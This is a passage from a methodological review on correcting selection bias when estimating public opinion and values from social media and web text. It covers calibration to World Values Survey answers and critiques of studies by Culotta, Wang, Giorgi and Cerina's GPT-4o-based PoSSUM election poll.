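An analyst can respond by dividing the cell further. Suppose that 60% of supporters and 20% of opponents in the example are interested in politics. Suppose also that 3% of interested people and 0.5% of everyone else write, whatever their views.

| Group | People | Authors | Support among authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interested in politics | 4,000 | 120 | 75% |
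| Not interested | 6,000 | 30 | 33% |

These rates produce the same 100 supporters and 50 opponents as before. But weighting the two groups by their population shares now gives exactly 50% (0.4 × 75% + 0.6 × 33%), because interest explains all the difference in writing rates. If supporters were also 1.25 times as likely to write as opponents with the same level of interest, the raw figure would be 71% and the weighted one 55%, so weighting by a trait that explains only part of the difference can still remove most of the error.

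Interest in politics is hard to measure from political posts, because anyone who writes them looks interested. A classifier that reads the posts might label all 150 authors as interested. A better label would come from what else each person writes about, or from a linked survey.

The population shares can also be hard to find. Election results supply the totals for past vote, but Bradley and colleagues note that party identification has no clear population benchmark, and US census agencies may not ask about political preference. Surveys do not fill the gap everywhere. In its spring 2026 survey, Pew Research Center did not ask people in India, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kenya and several other places to place themselves on an ideological scale (*Methodology*, 2026).

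### Calibrating text to survey answers

An analyst can measure the error directly wherever a survey included the same question, instead of looking for traits that explain it. The American survey panel AP-NORC did something similar in 2021, when it began weighting its COVID-19 surveys to match the CDC's vaccination figure. This weighting forces the error on vaccination to zero and may reduce it on related questions.

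The first step is to match a World Values Survey (WVS) item to a text measure, but some items don't suit this. For a study of language models, *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) selected 101 WVS questions, leaving out those about national party systems, local institutions, and a person's own health, happiness or neighbourhood. The same selection would make sense for text, since few posts state a position that a coder could compare with answers to the omitted questions.

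The remaining steps can follow Rystrøm and colleagues, who turned each WVS item into the share of people in favour by counting answers on one side of the scale's midpoint, and had a model code each generated statement as for, against or neither. For an item on whether divorce is justifiable, the analyst would code posts about divorce by authors in the country, ideally written during the survey's fieldwork. A post complaining about legal fees takes no position, and a post about making divorces quicker addresses a different question, even though its author probably has a view on whether divorce is justifiable. The analyst then averages by author, applies the demographic weights, and compares the result with the survey.

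Suppose the results for one country are as follows.

| Justifiable? | Text | Survey | Gap | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divorce | 75% | 60% | 15 points | 2.00 |
| Abortion | 60% | 40% | 20 points | 2.25 |
| Euthanasia | 40% | 27% | 13 points | 1.80 |

The last column divides the odds of support in the text by the odds in the survey. The result would equal the writing ratio if selection were the only source of error, but it also reflects coding errors and the difference between what people write and what they tell an interviewer.

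The typical ratio is 2. If the text shows 50% support for surrogacy, which the survey did not ask about, halving the odds gives an estimate of 33%. Subtracting the average gap of 16 points gives nearly the same answer, 34%. But if the text showed 10% support, subtraction would give −6%, while halving the odds would give 5%.

Before averaging the ratios, the analyst should reverse some items so that agreement always means the more permissive answer. If the text is more permissive than the public, it will show too much support for divorce and too little for teaching children to obey, and averaging those two ratios without reversing one of the items would hide the bias.

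### Whether the gap carries over

Applying the gap to surrogacy assumes that the ratio for surrogacy is similar to the ratios for the items the survey asked about. Data from Zhao and colleagues suggest that ratios can vary a lot. On average across topics, people were about twice as likely to share a view they thought the majority held, but the ratio was 4.09 for affirmative action and below 1 for drone warfare. With about 40 answers per topic, some of this spread is chance. Still, if the ratio for surrogacy were 4 instead of 2, the estimate would be 20% instead of 33%.

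Wedgwood and colleagues found that telling language models which country to consider brought their answers closer to the WVS on religion and gender roles, but questions about democracy and trust in institutions remained difficult. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* compared models with the WVS in 59 countries and found a closer match in richer ones. Neither study measured text directly, but if text follows a similar pattern, an analyst shouldn't assume that a gap between text and population on family values also applies to political trust, or that a gap found in Germany also applies to Nigeria.

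The analyst can test the assumption by hiding some of the survey's answers and trying to predict them. For the surrogacy estimate, the analyst would hide the answers on abortion, estimate the ratio from the other items, and compare the prediction with the survey's 40%. The ratios for divorce and euthanasia average 1.9, which would turn the text's 60% into 44%, 4 points too high. Repeating this for every item shows how large the errors usually are. If the new question is on an unfamiliar subject, hiding a whole subject at a time is a fairer test, because predicting answers on abortion from those on euthanasia is easier than predicting trust in the courts from either.

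An analyst should hide whole countries to test estimates for countries without a survey, and whole years to test estimates for years without one. The vaccination surveys show how a gap can change over time even if people's behaviour does not. Suppose vaccinated people are always 2.2 times as likely to respond. When 5% of people are vaccinated, the survey shows 10%, which is 5 points too high. When 60% are vaccinated, it shows 77%, which is 17 points too high. A correction in points estimated in January would be too small by May, but a correction to the odds would still work.

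The errors should be reported in percentage points, not only as correlations. The same positions tend to be popular in many countries, so a prediction that ignored the hidden country's text could still correlate well with its survey. For the same reason, the text-based prediction should have to beat one made from surveys alone, such as the average of neighbouring countries or the country's own result from the previous wave.

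### Why not just use the survey?

If a recent survey asked the question, the analyst should use it. Even a small new survey might be better than a large corpus. A random sample of 100 people has a standard error of about 5 points, far less than the 17-point error in the example. The WVS lets national teams add up to 40 questions.

Text is more useful than surveys for studying changes between survey waves and for questions that nobody asked at the time, since an analyst can't go back and interview people in 2019. Text is also necessary when the corpus itself is the subject. For example, measuring how far a model's training text departs from public opinion requires comparing the text with survey results.

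Calibrated text is useful in these ways, but they fall short of replacing surveys. If it predicts hidden items no better than the previous survey wave does, it adds nothing to the survey for that purpose.

### The World Values Survey as an anchor

The WVS data are getting old. In 2026, Wedgwood and colleagues were still using the 2017–2022 wave as the latest available. In a call for investigators a year after the eighth wave began, the World Values Survey (2025) named Canada and Thailand as the wave's first countries and listed 17 others where fieldwork was under way or due to start soon. Teams in Chile, Germany, Mexico and several other places were still looking for funding. The European Values Study's *EVS WVS cooperation agreement* (2023) schedules the joint survey in Europe for 2026 and 2027, so complete data for this wave are unlikely before then.

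Comparing text from 2026 with a survey from 2018 mixes the difference between writers and the public with eight years of change in values. The problem is worst for the values that change most. Overcoming Bias' *World Value Drift* summarises a study of 40 WVS questions in 76 countries from 1981 to 2022. Differences between countries grew by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable and by 42% on the importance of obedience in children. Rich Western countries had become more permissive, while Asian and African countries had changed little, so the same adjustment for time would not work for every country.

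The World Values Survey's coverage is also incomplete. The wave 8 organisers want to include more than 80 countries but are short of investigators in Central America, sub-Saharan Africa, South-East Asia and the Middle East, where several countries also have little web text. The rules published by WVS Indonesia allow teams to leave out some regions with less than 1% to 3% of a country's population.

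Surveys also miss people who stay silent. Pew Research Center's main American panel has a cumulative response rate of only 3%, counting everyone who declined to join or dropped out. The WVS is a different kind of survey, but IHSN's notes on its early waves describe non-response as a growing concern, and some countries in those waves used quotas instead of full random sampling. If the people who refuse interviews resemble the people who don't post, the survey and the text will err in the same direction. Suppose true support is 50%, the survey finds 55% and the text shows 67%. Calibrating the text perfectly to the survey would lower its figure to 55%, which is still 5 points too high.

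People may also give an interviewer the socially acceptable answer, especially face to face. If 30% of people think homosexuality is justifiable but only 20% will tell an interviewer so, a corpus of anonymous posts could be closer to the true figure than the survey, and calibrating it to the survey would make it less accurate. The survey can be more accurate where posts are easy to trace and interviews are confidential. A calibrated estimate therefore describes what people would tell an interviewer, which may not be what they believe.

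Comparisons between languages add another difficulty. The word that translates "justifiable" may be stronger in one language than in another, and people in some countries may choose the ends of a scale more readily. The text coder may also be stricter in some languages. Calibrating each country separately corrects for these differences if they are the same for every item. Applying one country's ratio to another does not correct for them, because the ratio also reflects how the survey was translated and the text was coded in the first country.

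### Reporting a range

Without any assumption about silent people, the text gives almost no information about the whole cell. In the first example, authors who support the statement are 1% of the cell and authors who oppose it are 0.5%, so true support could be anywhere from 1% to 99.5%.

Assuming a range for the writing ratio narrows this to something useful. Rearranging the formula for the odds gives

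$$p = \frac{t}{t + r(1-t)}$$

| Writing ratio | True support if the text shows 67% |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80% |
| 1 (ignorability) | 67% |
| 1.5 | 57% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 40% |

The shared survey items are the best source for the range. If their ratios run from 1.5 to 3, the analyst should report a range slightly wider than 40% to 57% to allow for random error. The range should also reflect doubts about the anchor. Bradley and colleagues did this by repeating their analysis assuming the CDC's counts were wrong by 5% or 10%.

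Some conclusions hold across a wide range of writing ratios. A majority in the text is also a majority in the cell unless the writing ratio exceeds the odds of support in the text. At 67% support, a ratio just above 2 would overturn the majority, and a ratio that high is quite plausible. At 90% support, the ratio would have to exceed 9.

An analyst can apply the same calculation to each cell before weighting. In the running example, the text shows 70% support among young authors and 30% among old ones, and weighting them equally gives 50%. If the writing ratio in each group could be anywhere from 1 to 2, support is between 54% and 70% among young people and between 18% and 30% among old people. The population figure is then between 36% and 50%, a range that includes the survey's 45%.

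## Tests against known population figures

Researchers can check a reweighted estimate when they already know the true figure. They have done so with local health statistics, census counts and election results. The main tests all used Twitter (now X), where profiles contain more information about their authors than most web pages do.

### Health in 100 American counties

The earliest of these tests, now mostly of historical interest, appeared in *Reducing Sampling Bias in Social Media Data for County Health Inference* (Culotta, 2014). Culotta collected 4.31 million geotagged tweets by 1.46 million people in the 100 most populous US counties to predict 27 local statistics, such as rates of obesity, smoking and child poverty. Culotta measured the share of each county's users who wrote words from categories such as positive emotion, fitted a regression to 80 counties at a time, and predicted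 the statistics for the other 20.

Culotta weighted users by gender, which he inferred from first names for 48% of them, and by race, which he inferred from profile descriptions for 32%. If a county was 60% female but only 30% of its users appeared to be women, each of those women counted twice. Weighting improved 20 of the 27 predictions and reduced the error by 4.3% on average, so an error of 10 points would fall to about 9.6.

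The inferred share of women in each county had a correlation of only 0.02 with the census share. The census shares all lay between about 48% and 54%, so there was little variation to detect, and the low correlation doesn't show that the labels were inaccurate. Weighting can still help by correcting for differences between counties in whether men or women tweet more. The 20 improvements are weaker evidence than 20 independent ones would be, because many of the statistics are related. For example, counties with a lot of poverty usually have a lot of smoking and obesity too.

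### Counting the people of Europe

Wang and colleagues chose a simpler target, the number of people living in each district of Europe. They took 3.2 million Twitter users in 30 countries who had tweeted in late 2015 or early 2016 and whose district they could identify. Their M3 classifier inferred each user's age and gender from the profile. The true populations came from the 2011 census.

Their method estimates inclusion probabilities, meaning the chance that a person of a given age and gender is on the platform. If a place has $N(a,g)$ residents of age $a$ and gender $g$, and $M(a,g)$ of them use Twitter, this probability is

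$$\pi(a,g) = \frac{M(a,g)}{N(a,g)}$$

An analyst who knew $\pi$ for every group could divide each group's user count by it and add up the results to get the population. Wang and colleagues worked in the other direction, learning $\pi$ from districts with known populations. Their first model assumes that $\pi$ for a group is the same in every district $i$ of a country:

$$N^i = \sum_{a,g} \frac{M^i(a,g)}{\pi(a,g)}$$

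Each district supplies one such equation, and a regression finds the values of $1/\pi$ that fit best. Suppose 5% of a country's young people and 1% of its old people use Twitter. The coefficients are then 20 and 100, so a district with 1,000 young users and 200 old ones should have 20,000 young residents and 20,000 old ones. The regression needs only each district's total population from the census, so it works even if the census publishes no table of age by gender.

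The second model allows $\pi$ to differ between districts, depending on how many people in the group use Twitter there:

$$\pi^i(a,g) = M^i(a,g)^{\nu} f_1(a) f_2(g)$$

Here $f_1$ and $f_2$ are adjustments for age and gender. Substituting this into the definition of $\pi$ gives

$$N^i(a,g) = \frac{M^i(a,g)^{1-\nu}}{f_1(a)\,f_2(g)}$$

Taking logarithms of both sides turns this into another regression. If $\nu$ is 0.5, a district with four times as many young male users as another has only twice as many young men, because the young men there are also twice as likely to use Twitter. This model does need a census table of age by gender for the districts used to fit it. In both models, the coefficients can vary by country around a European average.

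Wang and colleagues hid one district at a time, predicted its population from the rest, and averaged the percentage errors.

| What the model used | Average error |
|---|---|
| Total number of Twitter users | 88% |
| Users by age alone, or by gender alone | About 60% |
| Users by age and gender | 54% |
| Logarithms, with the census table of age by gender | 33% |

The drop from 88% to 54% is good evidence that the inferred traits contain useful information. The further drop to 33% is harder to interpret. A regression on raw counts minimises errors in numbers of people, so large cities dominate it, but the test measures percentage errors. An error of 50,000 people is 5% of a city of a million and 100% of a district of 50,000. A regression on logarithms minimises proportional errors, which are much closer to what the test measures. Wang and colleagues caution that they cannot separate the effect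 of using logarithms from the benefit of the census table, and none of their five models used logarithms without age and gender.

The average error was 81% when they hid every district in a country, so that the model had to rely on what it had learned from other countries. They describe this as nearly double the error with one district hidden, but it is more than double the 33%, so the two figures may not be exactly comparable. Inclusion probabilities learned in some countries were a poor guide to others, even though all the countries were European and had fairly similar access to the internet. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to correct text from countries without good population data.

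The first model's success at predicting totals also does not show that its inclusion probabilities are right. Suppose a classifier labels 10% of young users "old" and 10% of old users "young" in every district. A district with 1,000 young users and 200 old ones then appears to have 920 young users and 280 old ones. The regression fits coefficients of 10 and 110 instead of 20 and 100, and still predicts the district's population of 40,000 exactly. But the fitted model implies that 9,200 residents are young, when the true number is 20,000. Opinion estimates weighted with these coefficients would still be right if the labelling errors were unrelated to views, because the 100 young users labelled "old" get enough extra weight to make up for the shortfall in the other 900.

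Even correct inclusion probabilities would not test ignorability, since they describe who tweets and not what anyone thinks.

Some platforms publish counts of their users, so the analyst doesn't have to infer them. *How Biased is the Population of Facebook Users?* (Ribeiro, Benevenuto and Zagheni, 2020) counts American users by traits such as age, education and race, using Facebook's advertising tools, which report how many people an advert could reach. It compares these counts with official figures to derive correction factors. For people aged 20 to 39, Facebook reported more users than the census had residents, possibly because some people have several accounts. The inclusion probability for this group would be above 1, which is impossible, so a platform's own counts need checking too.

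### Standard weighting can make predictions worse

Giorgi, Lynn and colleagues (2021), in *Correcting Sociodemographic Selection Biases for Population Prediction from Social Media*, ran a test like Culotta's on 6.06 million Twitter users in 2,041 US counties, using tweets from 2009 to 2015. They predicted four figures for each county: deaths from heart disease, deaths from suicide, the share of adults in fair or poor health, and average life satisfaction. Life satisfaction is the closest of the four to a question of value, because it comes from a survey asking people to rate their lives on a five-point scale.

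The researchers inferred each user's age, gender, income and education from the words in their tweets. They then weighted the users to match the census figures for their county and averaged the users' word use within each county. A regression trained on nine tenths of the counties used these averages to predict four outcomes in the remaining tenth. The score was the correlation between predicted and true figures, averaged over the four outcomes. Without weighting, the score was 0.640.

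The table shows the score after weighting on different traits. The last two columns include fixes that Giorgi and colleagues developed after seeing the results in the first column.

| Traits used | Standard weighting | With trait estimates stretched | With thin groups merged too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.487 | 0.587 | 0.624 |
| Gender | 0.641 | 0.639 | 0.639 |
| Income | 0.599 | 0.625 | 0.674 |
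| Education | 0.648 | 0.648 | 0.648 |
| All four, by raking | 0.541 | 0.588 | 0.634 |

Standard weighting improved results slightly for education, made almost no difference for gender, and made them worse for age and income. Weighting by age cut the correlation for life satisfaction from 0.445 to 0.239. Weighting by several traits together gave worse results than not weighting at all.

Giorgi and colleagues blame two problems, the first of which is shrinkage. Statistical models tend not to make extreme predictions, which pulls their estimates towards the average of the people in their training data. The effect is visible when the inferred traits are compared with Pew Research Center surveys of Twitter users.

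| Trait | Population (census) | Twitter users, inferred from tweets | Twitter users, from surveys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median age | 39.3 | 22.1 | 28.8 |
| Median income | $48,280 | $36,437 | $58,660 |
| Female | 50.4% | 53.8% | 48.3% |
| Has a bachelor's degree | 22.3% | 40.5% | 42.9% |

The first two columns are averages across counties and the last is national, so small differences mean little, but the difference in income is not small. Twitter users earned more than the population according to the surveys, but the inferred incomes made them look poorer than the population. Weighting therefore gave extra weight to high earners, whom Twitter already over-represented. The inferred and surveyed figures agree best on education, which is also the only trait for which standard weighting clearly helped.

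Correlation, a conventional check of accuracy, would have missed the problem with age. In earlier tests, the age estimates had a correlation of 0.86 with the ages people reported, but the correlation would be the same if every estimate were ten years too low. Weighting requires the right number of people in each age band, so the estimates must be accurate in years.

The second problem is that some groups contain very few users. The census figures divided adults into about ten bands each for age and income, while some counties had only 100 users. Suppose 18% of a county's residents are 65 or over, but only one of its 100 users has that label. That user gets a weight of 18, so one person's tweets make up 18% of the county's average. Shrinkage makes this worse because it empties the highest and lowest bands.

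### How the fixes work

The first fix, estimator redistribution, stretches the inferred traits until they match the surveys of Twitter users. Suppose the surveys show that 40% of users are under 30 and 35% are between 30 and 50. The analyst sorts all users by inferred age and assigns the lowest 40% to the first band and the next 35% to the second. If the inferred ages in that second group run from 22 to 27, the analyst spreads them evenly over the range from 30 to 50:

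$$d_t = \left(d_s - \min\nolimits_s\right)\frac{\max_t - \min_t}{\max_s - \min_s} + \min\nolimits_t$$

Here $d_s$ is the inferred age, $d_t$ is the corrected one, and the minimum and maximum are the ends of the band before ($s$) and after ($t$) stretching. An inferred age of 24 becomes 38, since (24 − 22) × 20/5 + 30 = 38. The correction keeps users in the same order, so it relies on the original estimates to rank users by age and changes only the ages themselves. It also requires a good survey of the platform's users, which doesn't exist for web page authors in general.

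Redistribution raised the score for age from 0.487 to 0.587 and for income from 0.599 to 0.625. Both were still below 0.640, the score without weighting.

The second fix, adaptive binning, merges bands that have too few users. If the smallest band in a county falls below a set minimum, the analyst combines it with the smaller of its neighbouring bands, and repeats this until every band is large enough. Suppose the age bands have 60, 45, 20 and 8 users and the minimum is 50. The 8 users join the 20, and those 28 then join the 45, leaving bands of 60 and 73. Merging makes the weights less extreme, but the analyst can no longer correct for differences within a merged band. With a minimum of 50 users, weighting by income finally beat no weighting, by 0.674 to 0.640. With a minimum of 1,000, most counties had too few users for much correction, and the scores fell back towards 0.640.

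The third fix, informed smoothing, adds $k$ imaginary users to each county, with the same mix of traits as the county's population. If $N_d$ of the county's $N$ users are in group $d$, and the group's share of the population is $P_d$, the analyst treats the group's share of users as

$$Q_d = \frac{N_d + kP_d}{N + k}$$

In the county with 100 users, one of whom is 65 or over, setting $k$ to 10 raises that group's share of users from 1% to 2.5% and lowers its weight from 18 to about 7. In a county with 10,000 users, 100 of them in that age group, the weight falls only from 18 to 17.7. Smoothing moderates the weights mainly where data are sparse, much like the partial pooling in MRP, and leaves a county with very few users almost unweighted.

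### What the fixes achieved

Giorgi and colleagues got their best results by combining all three fixes and weighting on income alone or on income and education. They used a minimum of 50 users per band and set $k$ to 10.

| Outcome | Correlation without weighting | Correlation with best weighting | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease deaths | 0.753 | 0.769 | 56% → 59% |
| Suicide deaths | 0.614 | 0.626 | 37% → 39% |
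| Life satisfaction | 0.445 | 0.542 | 19% → 29% |
| Fair or poor health | 0.746 | 0.778 | 55% → 60% |

All four gains are statistically significant. Explained variance rose by 53% for life satisfaction, but from a low starting point, so the typical error of those predictions fell by only about 8%. For the other three outcomes, explained variance rose by between 4% and 9%.

The true gains may be a little smaller than reported, because Giorgi and colleagues tried many combinations of traits and settings and reported the scores of those that did best in the same cross-validation. Some of these will have done best partly by luck. Nearly the same settings worked best for all four outcomes, which is reassuring.

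Part of the gain in predicting health could also come from the census information in the weights, rather than from a more faithful representation of residents' language. Weighting by income makes a county's average word use reflect how rich its residents are, and rich counties tend to be healthier. Comparing the weighted text with a model that used the census figures directly would help to settle this, but the reported baseline was unweighted text.

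Three of the four outcomes are age-adjusted, so statisticians had already removed the effect of each county's age mix, and weighting the text to match that mix was the wrong correction. But this can't be the main reason weighting by age did so badly, because results worsened most for life satisfaction, which was not described as age-adjusted.

Culotta's standard weighting seems to have worked because it avoided both problems. The 100 counties averaged 14,500 users, and the two traits had only two groups each. An analyst with thousands of authors per country and a few broad groups is in a similar position. An analyst who wants ten age bands in a country with 100 authors should expect results like those in the first column of the earlier table.

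Neither study shows that weighting gives correct absolute levels. Both trained a regression on true figures from other counties, which removes any bias that all counties share. If Twitter users everywhere sounded twice as cheerful as their neighbours, the regression would predict life satisfaction just as well. A plain weighted average of expressed values would keep that bias.

Researchers can also compare the text with figures for the group that wrote it, rather than for the whole population. Giorgi and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Weeg and others, who compared how often people mentioned 22 diseases on Twitter with how common the diseases were. Using disease rates among Twitter users instead of the whole population nearly doubled the accuracy. This suggests that the tweets did reflect the people who wrote them, and that much of the original error came from differences between Twitter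 users and the whole population.

### An election poll from social media profiles

*PoSSUM* (Cerina, 2025) came closest to testing every step of the method on opinions. In the PoSSUM procedure, a language model fills in a survey on behalf of real social media users, based on their posts. The procedure builds on a 2023 paper by Cerina and Raymond Duch. Cerina credits that paper with a theory of how to make population estimates from unrepresentative social media samples, and with evidence that language models infer users' preferences at least as well as people do. Cerina ran five polls this way before the 2024 US presidential election, using a May 2024 version of GPT-4o.

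Each poll began with a search for people who had posted on X in the past week. Half of the search covered posts that mentioned any of the candidates, and the other half covered trending topics, to reach people who care less about politics. GPT-4o then removed organisations, bots and people outside the United States. It also predicted each user's sex, age, income, race and 2020 vote, and the procedure dropped users whose group had already filled its quota.

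For the remaining users, the procedure collected 20 recent posts, or 40 for those found through trending topics. GPT-4o read these along with the profile and chose the most likely answer to each survey question, giving its reasons first. Cerina worded the voting question four ways and took the majority answer, since small changes in wording can change a model's answer. An MRP model then turned the answers into estimates for each state.

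The final poll, from 17 to 26 October, had 1,054 users. It gave Donald Trump a 65% chance of winning and correctly predicted 50 of the 51 contests (the states and the District of Columbia), missing only Nevada. The estimated margins ranked the states in nearly the same order as the actual margins, with a rank correlation of 0.97.

The margins themselves were less accurate. Their root-mean-square error was 7.3 points across all states and about 3 points in the seven swing states. PoSSUM underestimated Trump's margin by 2.6 points on average. Only 61% of the true margins fell inside its 90% intervals, so the intervals were much too narrow. In Cerina's comparison, PoSSUM's errors were about the same size as the average pollster's. In the states each firm had polled, they were 1.1 points smaller than YouGov's and 2.2 points larger than AtlasIntel's.

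### How much came from the 2020 results

PoSSUM used data from the previous election at almost every stage. The quotas included 2020 vote, and one of the four prompts gave GPT-4o the 2020 results in the user's state. The population table for post-stratification included 2020 vote, adjusted to match the official results. The regression used each user's inferred 2020 vote, each state's 2020 result, and the interaction between them.

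These ingredients can reproduce most of an election map without any new information. Suppose the model estimates that 90% of each party's 2020 voters will vote the same way again. Whatever people post, it then predicts that a state that was 60% Republican will be 58% Republican and a 40% Republican state will be 42%, so the states stay in the right order. If the true loyalty rate is higher than 90%, the predictions are too close to an even split, which is the error PoSSUM made in states that one party dominates. Cerina anticipated this and added the interaction to counter it, but the correction was evidently too weak.

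Trump won six states in 2024 that Joe Biden had won in 2020, so repeating the 2020 winners would have predicted 45 of the 51 contests correctly. PoSSUM estimated that the national margin would move 2.5 points towards the Republicans. Adding that shift to every state's 2020 margin would have predicted 50 correctly, missing only Michigan. Repeating the 2020 margins unchanged would have given a typical error of about 5 points, smaller than PoSSUM's 7.3.

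The 50 correct calls are therefore weak evidence that the posts contained any information about individual states. PoSSUM's main success was detecting the national shift towards the Republicans, though it estimated less than half of the true shift of 5.9 points.

Even the direction may not have come from the posts. GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023, so it did not include the result, but it probably included polls from that year. Cerina suggests that these outdated polls may explain why PoSSUM overestimated minor candidates, and they could also have affected the estimates for the two main parties. Cerina acknowledges that a simpler method might have done as well by drawing on what the model had learned in training. Running the same procedure with the posts removed or swapped between users could test whether the posts made a difference.

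Many conventional pollsters also weight on past votes, so using them is not a flaw in itself, but it changes what the test can show. An estimate of values that used the previous wave of the WVS in the same way would look accurate for any country where values had barely changed.

### Errors for subgroups and minor candidates

State estimates can hide large errors for particular groups of voters. No official results exist for these groups, so Cerina compared PoSSUM with the average of other polls. The table shows how far each group's margin moved towards the Republicans after 2020, in percentage points.

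| Group | PoSSUM | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| All voters | 2.5 | 5.9 (official result) |
| Black | 8.7 | 8.4 |
| Hispanic | 1.1 | 18.9 |
| Aged 18 to 25 | 1.9 | 21.4 |
| Aged 65 or over | 0.0 | −3.0 |
| College graduates | 3.5 | 13.5 |

The benchmarks are rough. For instance, many polls used wider age bands, which accounts for part of the gap among the youngest voters. Conventional pollsters also made large errors. YouGov, for example, found a shift of 0.5 points among Black voters, while other polls averaged 10.6.

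PoSSUM's failure with Hispanic voters is probably a case of differential error, in which mistakes in labeling people's demographics depend on their opinions. Cerina suspects that GPT-4o tended to label right-leaning Hispanic users as White because its labels reflected the stereotype that minorities don't support Republicans. Suppose 45 of 100 Hispanic users are Republicans, and the model labels 15 of them as White. Only 30 of the remaining 85 are Republicans, so support appears to be 35% instead of 45%. This kind of error would make it hard to measure any group's shift away from its stereotype, which is often the change researchers most want to detect.

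In pilot runs, GPT-4o seemed to exaggerate how strongly people without degrees supported Trump, so Cerina weighted on income instead of education. Cerina now regrets making that choice without a proper comparison, given the 10-point error for graduates.

With all five polls pooled, PoSSUM overestimated support for Robert F. Kennedy Jr. by 3.6 points and for the academic Cornel West by 3 points, although minor candidates won very few votes. Apart from outdated polls, Cerina suggests that X attracts people with unconventional politics and that the model had no information about Kennedy's endorsement of Trump. Ordinary classification errors could also inflate the estimates. If 0.5% of people support a candidate and the model wrongly assigns 3% of everyone else to that candidate, the estimate is about 3.5%. The same error can inflate estimates of rare values in a text corpus, and demographic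 weights do not remove it.

Nobody can repeat the test exactly, because OpenAI has since changed GPT-4o and newer models have the 2024 result in their training data. Even during the campaign, later versions of GPT-4o refused to infer users' traits so often that Cerina could use only the May version. A stronger model would probably make fewer labelling mistakes, but a fair test needs an election that is not in its training data. Cerina also suggests matching survey respondents with their own posts, which would show how often the model infers a person's traits correctly.

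### Testing values from a web corpus

None of these studies infers who wrote a web corpus, weights those writers to match a population and compares their values with the WVS. Wang and colleagues tested inferred traits but not opinions. Culotta and Giorgi and colleagues predicted health and life satisfaction using true figures from other places. Cerina measured votes, which people discuss far more explicitly than most values. Xu and colleagues compared web corpora with survey answers in the study of Supreme Court cases described earlier, but they did not weight the writers.

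A direct test could hide each country's survey answers and predict them from weighted text, as in the calibration tests described earlier. These predictions should be compared with those from the previous survey and from unweighted text, because Giorgi and colleagues found that weighting can make predictions worse. Suppose the typical error is 15 points for unweighted text, 10 for weighted text and 5 for the previous survey. Weighting reduces the error, but the previous survey is still a better predictor for anyone who has it. The text would still be useful if adding it to that survey brought the error below 5 points.

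Researchers should choose the settings without using data from the hidden countries. They should also keep each author's inferred traits the same across questions, so that nobody can adjust the labels until the answers match. Social media is easier to start with because profiles can be used to check at least some of the labels. If weighting failed there, it would be unlikely to succeed on anonymous web pages.
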